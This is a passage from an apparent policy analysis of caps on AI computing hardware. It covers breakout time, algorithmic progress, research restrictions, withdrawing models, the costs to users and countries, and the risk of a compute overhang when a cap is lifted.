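| 0 | 8,000 | 8,000 | 8,000 |
| 1 | 5,300 | 2,700 | 1,300 |
| 2 | 3,600 | 890 | 220 |
| 3 | 2,400 | 300 | 37 |
| 5 | 1,100 | 33 | 1 |

If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, the authority has to cut the cap by two-thirds every year, or about 9% a month. If it made the cuts only once a year, breakout time would fall from 12 months to four before each review. To guarantee a full year throughout, the authority would have to set the cap at 2,700 from the beginning.

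Lower caps also have to apply to hidden hardware. If algorithms improve threefold each year, then after two years authorities would need to find every undeclared site with more than 890 H100s, and sites of that size are already hard to distinguish from ordinary commercial buildings. Scher and Thiergart conclude that monitoring must cover more compute over time or cover a large amount from the start.

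The cap can only be lowered so far. *The Closing Window* warns that limits on compute would probably become unworkable if someone could train a catastrophically dangerous model on a single consumer chip. In the example above, the cap would fall to a single H100 after about eight years at threefold annual progress, five years at sixfold and three at twentyfold.

The authority also has to decide how quickly to lower the cap. A fixed schedule is predictable and doesn't require a new vote each time. But estimates of algorithmic progress range from almost none to 50-fold a year or more, so any schedule could easily be much too slow or needlessly harsh.

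Alternatively, the authority could wait for evidence, lowering the cap only when a model reaches a chosen test score with less compute than any earlier model. However, the most worrying improvements might be those a violator keeps secret, and a pause would leave fewer new models to measure.

Measurements are also noisy. Ho and colleagues tested whether their method could detect a sudden doubling in the speed of AI progress. In simulations with moderate noise, the method took two or three months to detect the doubling, but it also gave a false alarm 38% of the time on average when there was no acceleration. They recommend it only as a prompt for further investigation.

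A schedule with exceptions seems better than either approach alone. The cap would fall automatically at a cautious rate, and the authority could postpone a cut if the evidence showed that progress had slowed. A deadlock would leave the stricter rule in force. The authority should also be able to make emergency cuts. Under the September proposal, for example, it would reduce the amount of compute anyone may hold if someone released a powerful open model that exceeded the permitted level.

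Owners would have good reason to resist repeated cuts, since each would take chips they had bought legally. Governments might also be tempted to leave the agreement before a large cut rather than hand over hardware that would help them in a race.

### Restricting research on efficiency

Slowing algorithmic progress would make such drastic cuts unnecessary. If research restrictions reduced it from threefold to 1.5-fold a year, as Rahman assumes, the cap in the example could be 1,100 H100s after five years, rather than 33 without the restrictions. *The Closing Window* concludes that governments would probably need some research restrictions to restrain AI for more than a few months.

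Scher and colleagues want to ban research that leads towards superintelligence or makes the agreement harder to verify, while leaving other uses of AI alone. Authorities would enforce the ban through methods such as interviews and whistleblowers. Enforcement would be easier because relatively few people can advance the frontier, and other governments might notice if several of them disappeared into a secret programme.

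The objections to restricting algorithm research are serious. Researchers don't need large facilities to devise a new algorithm, and they can describe it in a short document. They could also move to a country that refused to cooperate. States that won't let inspectors into military data centres may be just as reluctant to open classified research programmes, even ones unrelated to AI, and rivals then couldn't be sure that those states were complying.

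Drawing the line between forbidden and useful research would also be difficult. A method that makes models cheaper to run can save electricity and lower prices for customers, but some of the same techniques may make training cheaper. A ban broad enough to cover all the dangerous work would also stop research that nobody considers dangerous.

Existing knowledge can spread even if nobody discovers anything new. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* found that developers' private methods made up to a 61-fold difference in the compute needed to reach a given ability. A violator with poor methods could therefore gain almost as much from one well-informed recruit as from nearly four years of threefold progress a year. Preventing this would require restrictions on hiring and much better security at AI companies.

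Automation could defeat the policy altogether, because interviews and employment records can reveal what human researchers are doing but don't help if AI models do the research. Scher and Thiergart note that algorithm research may be among the first intellectual work that AI automates, and that developers can use a better algorithm in their very next run. Once models can do this research, authorities would also have to monitor how people use them.

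Research restrictions are still worthwhile because they make every other part of the system last longer. But it would be unwise to set a cap on the assumption that they will stop progress completely. Rahman's 1.5-fold rate is only a guess, so an authority should lower the cap faster than that until it has evidence that the restrictions are working.

### Withdrawing models

The last option is to destroy existing models so that a violator can't build on them. The September proposal questions whether controlling future models is enough, because the best current ones may already speed up AI research considerably. It calls for destroying the weights of at least OpenAI's GPT-6 and Anthropic's Mythos and Fable 5.1. This would also stop competitors from distilling these models.

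Destroying existing models could work only for those whose weights had never left their developers. Once thousands of people have downloaded an open model, nobody can recall it, so anyone could start from at least the most capable open model. If open models are six to eight months behind closed ones, destroying the closed ones would set a violator back by only about that long at the recent pace of development, though closing that gap could take longer under a strict cap.

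Even for closed models, other governments could not be certain that the developer had destroyed every copy, because developers spread copies of a model over many chips during training and save many intermediate versions. *The Closing Window* calls verifiable deletion an unsolved problem and argues that a developer of a catastrophically dangerous model would at least need continued monitoring. A country that really deleted its best models might fear that its rival had not done the same.

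Withdrawing existing models would also take useful services away from millions of people. MIRI's proposed agreement would let people keep using these models, which makes it easier to accept but still leaves violators with models to build on. A compromise would be to keep the most capable models running in a few secure data centres and restrict who can use them. Developers already restrict access in some cases, and Anthropic reportedly cut off OpenAI employees' access to its Claude models. Such restrictions make distillation harder, but a violator might still collect outputs through customers who appear legitimate.

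If governments leave a powerful model in use, they can compensate with a lower cap on hardware. The September proposal illustrates this with two pauses that might have about the same breakout time. One permits GPT-6, and the other permits only a weaker model but twice as many chips. Nobody has measured the actual tradeoff between model capability and number of chips, but governments would have to estimate it before deciding which models to keep.

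## What a cap costs and what happens when it is lifted

For a fixed training limit, doubling the breakout time requires halving the permitted throughput. At 40% utilisation in 16-bit arithmetic, 8,000 H100-equivalents take one year to perform 10²⁶ FLOP, 4,000 take two years and 2,000 take four.

Companies already run far more hardware than that. Epoch AI lists 39 large data centres in operation on 10 June 2026, with a combined throughput equivalent to about 7.7 million H100s. The table applies caps of different strictness to those sites. The last three columns are calculated from Epoch AI's figures, with each H100 rated at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s.

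| Cap per site | H100-equivalents allowed | Sites above the cap | Hardware the sites could keep | Time for 10²⁶ FLOP at one site |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | largest site has 760,000 | none | 100% | 4 days |
| 10²⁰ FLOP/s | 100,000 | 25 | 44% | 29 days |
| 5 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s | 50,000 | 34 | 25% | 58 days |
| 10¹⁹ FLOP/s | 10,000 | 39 | 5% | 289 days |
| 5 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s | 5,000 | 39 | 2.5% | 1.6 years |
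| 10¹⁷ FLOP/s | 100 | 39 | 0.05% | 79 years |

Against a run of 10²⁶ FLOP, a moderate cap would remove most of the hardware that a strict cap would, but provide little of the delay. A cap of 10²⁰ FLOP/s would remove more than half of the hardware at these sites and add 25 days to the run. Halving the cap from 10¹⁹ to 5 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s would remove another 2.5% and add 289 days. A moderate cap makes more sense if the danger begins at 10²⁷ FLOP, because all the times in the table are then ten times as long.

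The number of sites above 10²⁰ FLOP/s depends on how regulators rate chips. If they used the faster 8-bit speed, it would be 34 of the 39 sites instead of 25. The number also depends on estimates that can change a lot. Epoch AI's June list gave Alibaba's Zhangbei site about 130,000 H100-equivalents, but Globaia (2026), which republishes Epoch AI's data, listed only 32,000 by September. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates* (2026), Meta's sites at Aiken and Los Lunas passed 100,000 in the autumn. An authority would need owners to declare their chips, since estimates from satellite images can be wrong about whether a site exceeds 10²⁰ FLOP/s.

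The number of sites above 10¹⁷ FLOP/s is much harder to estimate, because 100 H100s fit in a shipping container. In *Largest AI Data Center*, Epoch AI estimated that its list covered 26% of the world's AI computing capacity in March 2026, which leaves about 15 million H100-equivalents elsewhere. If a tenth of those were in clusters of 100 to 1,000, there would be 1,500 to 15,000 such clusters. This is only an illustration, but it suggests a licensing threshold of 10¹⁷ FLOP/s would cover thousands of operators.

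Under a cap on each site, owners could keep their extra chips by spreading them over more sites. By September, the sites in Globaia's copy had 13.9 million H100-equivalents and had cost about $502 billion. Housing those chips at 10,000 per site would take about 1,400 sites, compared with the 99 Epoch AI tracked in November. Owners would lose much of what they had spent on large buildings. A cap on each owner would prevent the spread, but owners would then have to give up their extra chips.

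### Who would bear the cost

People who use AI services would probably lose the most. The Institute for Law & AI notes that running a popular model can eventually take several orders of magnitude more compute than training it. A cap that counted all work equally would therefore mainly reduce services, and companies would have to raise prices or ration access.

A strict cap would also affect smaller developers. Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (2026), an investor's survey of AI hardware, lists a cluster of 13,800 recent Nvidia chips that the French company Mistral was bringing into service. At roughly 2.5 H100-equivalents per chip, the cluster's throughput is about three and a half times a cap of 10¹⁹ FLOP/s.

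How much a cap harms science depends on how researchers use AI. Even ControlAI acknowledges that AlphaFold and its successors led to major advances in biology and that mathematicians increasingly use AI agents. Training AlphaFold 2 took less than 10²³ FLOP, which 100 H100s could perform in a month. The final run would therefore have been possible even at a site just below the strictest threshold in the table, though earlier experiments would have taken longer. Mathematicians who rely on a frontier model, however, need someone to keep running it at a much larger site.

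A cap would keep some countries from adding computing hardware. The US government's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, now defunct, would have sorted countries into tiers with different restrictions on chip exports, according to AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025). *The AI Diffusion Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argued that the rule would seriously harm Malaysia, which was on track to have the world's third-largest data-centre industry by 2026, and countries such as India, Indonesia and the United Arab Emirates. It rejected the argument that these countries needed less compute because few of them had been serious contenders in AI.

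That rule treated countries differently by design. An equal cap on every site would first constrain American companies, which own most of the largest sites. But it would also stop other countries from catching up in hardware, and they might consider it unfair to impose a limit after the United States had trained its models.

### Letting monitored inference continue

A cap could exempt chips that run models for customers under supervision, which is how Scher and colleagues would keep existing models in use. The metered licences in Keep the Future Human could also set separate allowances for training and inference. In principle, such an exemption could let the 39 sites keep all their hardware instead of 5%.

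Auditors would then have to replace the protection the cap had given. If the authority allowed 10,000 H100-equivalents of unverified work at each site, auditors would have to account for 95% of the computing at the average site on the June list, 98.7% at the largest, and 99.3% at Colossus 2, which has grown since then. The exemption also gives no protection against an owner who openly breaks the agreement.

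The AI Futures Project thinks interviews with whistleblowers might be enough to verify how companies within one country divide their compute, if the government is willing to impose harsh penalties. The project would still prefer auditors with as much access as a trusted employee. Rival countries would need stronger evidence, perhaps from devices that record network traffic. Unless engineers found a way to prevent it, those devices could expose customers' private conversations.

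The exemption also costs companies money. If the law required a company to use all its compute for outside customers, the company would have to leave some chips idle whenever it had too few customers. Audits would probably burden small providers more than large ones, since a permanent inspection team costs about the same whether it watches 20,000 chips or a million.

### Whether compute measures danger

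Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024) argues that training compute lacks the well-established link to harm that lets doctors use low birth weight to identify infants who need extra care. Cohere develops AI models, so it has an interest in the question, but its argument is serious. Better data, fine-tuning and new designs can all make a model more capable without a larger training run. Falcon-180B, with 180 billion parameters, performed worse than a version of Llama 3 with 8 billion. A model's danger also depends on its training data, its safeguards and who uses it. Cohere fears that regulators would scrutinise harmless large models while developers adjusted their training to stay below the threshold.

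The Falcon example is weak because it compares parameter counts. Training compute also depends on the amount of data, so a small model can take a lot of compute if its developers train it on enough text. Cohere also wrote in 2024 that existing models were unlikely to reach the thresholds then in law. Grok 4 has since exceeded the higher one about fivefold.

Critics have a better example in biology. President Biden's executive order set a separate reporting threshold of 10²³ FLOP for models trained on biological sequences, a thousandth of its general threshold. Under a cap of 8,000 H100s, a run of that size takes less than nine hours. A throughput cap that leaves room for ordinary computing cannot delay such a model for long.

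The Institute for Law & AI accepts much of this criticism. It defends using compute because regulators can measure it objectively, estimate it before training and verify it afterwards, and because a high threshold spares universities and small companies. It sees the threshold as a first filter for deciding which models regulators should examine more closely, and it wants a way to update the number.

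That reply works better for a reporting rule than for a cap. A developer whose harmless model falls under a reporting rule has to do some paperwork and testing, but a cap would prevent anyone from building that model in a reasonable time. However, a cap can tolerate some errors that would discredit a reporting rule, because the case for a cap requires only that dangerous models need a lot of compute, not that every large model is dangerous. Inefficient large models like Falcon-180B therefore don't undermine that case, but a small model that could do serious harm would.

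### Whether governments would accept a cap

A cap strict enough to gain a year would have to overcome opposition from some of the world's richest companies. In a critique of *A Narrow Path*, the blogger starship006 (2024) called the plan's safety conditions costly and the measures to meet them likely to be unpopular. The critique focused on a ban on AI playing a major role in improving AI, which companies would resist because it interferes with their basic work. The objection applies at least as well to a rule that would take away most of their chips. starship006 would prefer that safety advocates push for moderately costly measures.

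ControlAI proposes a conditional global agreement. It warns that if only the United States stopped building data centres, companies could move abroad or put the same money and talent into better algorithms. The AI Futures Project is more willing for the United States to slow down first. It estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted, partly because Chinese companies learn from American models. That would leave some time for a domestic slowdown, and the experience might make an international deal easier. The project suggests starting with small trials, such as requiring companies to devote 5 to 20% of their compute to safety research.

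Support for slowing AI grew more visible in 2026, but that support didn't necessarily extend to a cap. In the summer, more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter, Pacing the Frontier. According to the AI Futures Project, which quotes the letter, they asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed "to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". This request doesn't commit them to any particular limit or bind their employers.

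The AI Futures Project favours slower development, but none of its four main options limits how much hardware a company may own. Two of them are a pause and minimum shares of compute for customers and safety. A third would forbid companies to use a model for AI research until about nine months after its training ended. The fourth would limit the risk a company may create, as judged by outside assessors, for example to a 1% chance of an existential catastrophe per month. The project's members disagree about whether to slow down aggressively now, but all support moderate trials.

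*AI breakout time*, the September proposal based on the Iran deal, calls for limits on chips but says that capping the number per owner is not enough by itself.

The US government has accepted a binding threshold on computing power in one case, the November 2026 export rule aimed at China and other restricted countries. The rule is evidence that a government will limit its rivals' compute, but agreeing to limit its own would be a much bigger step.

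### Who gains power from licences

Licences can protect the companies that are best at getting them. SemiAnalysis' *2025 AI Diffusion Export Controls* argued that the AI Diffusion Rule was clearly designed to favour Google, Microsoft and Amazon over foreign cloud providers. A compute cap with exemptions could have a similar effect, since the largest companies can afford the lawyers and auditors and have the most to gain from keeping competitors out. A licensing authority could also shut down any company that displeased the government.

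One reply is that a numerical limit leaves officials less discretion than the alternatives. The AI Futures Project points out that a compute-based slowdown applies to all frontier companies equally, whereas officials who assess each company's risk could treat a disfavoured company more harshly. A company could still bribe officials to ignore forbidden work, but this would be easier to prove when the rule is a number.

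A cap might even disperse power. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* warns that limits on training compute could erase the leading companies' advantage and leave more developers close to the frontier. That would help competition but possibly hurt safety, because more companies would have to agree on any later precaution. A uniform cap narrows the gap between large and small companies, but discretionary exemptions widen it, so the effect on power depends mostly on how easily a small company can get the same exemptions as a large one.

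### When lifting a limit leads to a jump

Chips and better methods may accumulate while a limit is in force. If the limit then ends, developers could use them all at once and make several years of progress in a few months. Researchers call this stored potential an *overhang*.

AI Impacts, which studies the future of AI, identifies two conditions for a jump, neither of which is certain. The limit must end suddenly or developers must find a way around it, and developers must be able to catch up with where they would have been without it.

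A limit could end suddenly if a law expired, a court struck it down or a government panicked about a rival's progress. If the limit lasts, or if authorities raise it slowly, the overhang does no harm.

It is less certain that developers would catch up. In one simple model, they return at once to the path they would have followed. In another, they resume at their old pace, so a two-year pause leaves them two years behind. AI Impacts expects a result somewhere in between. A team should do better at a 10²⁸ FLOP training run if it completed a 10²⁷ FLOP run the year before, and a pause removes that practice. Developers also lose some of the revenue, investment and staff that each new model attracts, and the help it would have given their researchers.

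ControlAI and AI Impacts disagree about whether a cap would speed up work on algorithms. ControlAI expects companies that cannot build data centres to spend more on algorithms, and it cites a more than 500-fold fall in the cost of training a model like GPT-2, from about $43,000 to $73. Part of that fall must come from cheaper computing, since the figures are in dollars. AI Impacts doubts that companies would make much extra progress, because if they could improve their algorithms faster by spending more, they would have good reason to do so even without a cap.

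The size of the potential jump depends on what the agreement limited. Suppose governments ban training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP and abandon the ban at the start of 2028. The table shows the largest run the biggest site could then complete in 90 days, at 40% utilisation in 16-bit arithmetic.

| Rules until 2028 | H100-equivalents at the largest site | FLOP in the first 90 days | Multiple of the old limit |
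|---|---|---|---|
| Training limit only | 3,700,000 (Meta's planned Hyperion site) | 1.2 × 10²⁸ | 115 |
| Training limit and a freeze on hardware | 1,475,000 (Colossus 2) | 4.6 × 10²⁷ | 46 |
| Training limit and a cap of 10¹⁹ FLOP/s per site | 10,000 | 3.1 × 10²⁵ | 0.3 |

A limit on training totals leaves the largest overhang because companies can keep building data centres for their customers. Freezing the hardware stops the overhang from growing but doesn't remove it, since today's largest sites could already exceed the limit many times over. The strict cap removes the overhang at first, so developers would have to buy and connect more chips before they could train above the old limit. This holds only if the chips taken out of service to meet the cap are hard to bring back. If owners had merely sealed them or moved them to nearby buildings, they might restore a large site in months.

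Better methods add to the jump if the training limit is far below the frontier, as MIRI's is. The first large run after the limit ends could then combine the hardware with several years of improved methods, though restrictions on research would reduce that improvement. If the limit is near the frontier and developers keep building lawful models, they put new methods into those models gradually, so only the hardware adds to the jump.

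A comment under AI Impacts' post describes another kind of overhang. GPT-4 probably took about 10,000 chips to train but could run on about eight. If a training limit leaves the world's chips in place, anyone who trains a dangerous model could run a huge number of copies. A site with a million chips could run 125,000 copies of a model that needed eight.

The AI Futures Project describes compute left over from an international deal as "dry tinder" that could fuel very fast progress if the deal collapsed. Its Plan A scenario therefore includes "mutually assured compute destruction". Both sides would stand to lose their chips, so neither could expect to benefit from them after a collapse.

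A jump after the limit suddenly ended would be dangerous mainly because it could rush developers through the period when time for safety research is most valuable. AI Impacts argues that this period comes shortly before AI becomes very dangerous, when researchers have more capable models to study and a clearer idea of the problem. However, an overhang cancels the benefit of a pause only if nobody used the extra years well. Even a pause that ended in a jump might have given governments time to prepare inspectors and test safeguards.

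AI Impacts advises governments to plan the end of a cap when they introduce it. They could replace it with safety audits of large training runs or raise it gradually. If an agreement started with a cap of 10,000 H100-equivalents per site and doubled it every six months, the cap would permit another site the size of Colossus 2 after about 3.6 years. Each doubling would halve breakout time, so the authority would have to be able to stop the schedule whenever verification or safety research fell behind.
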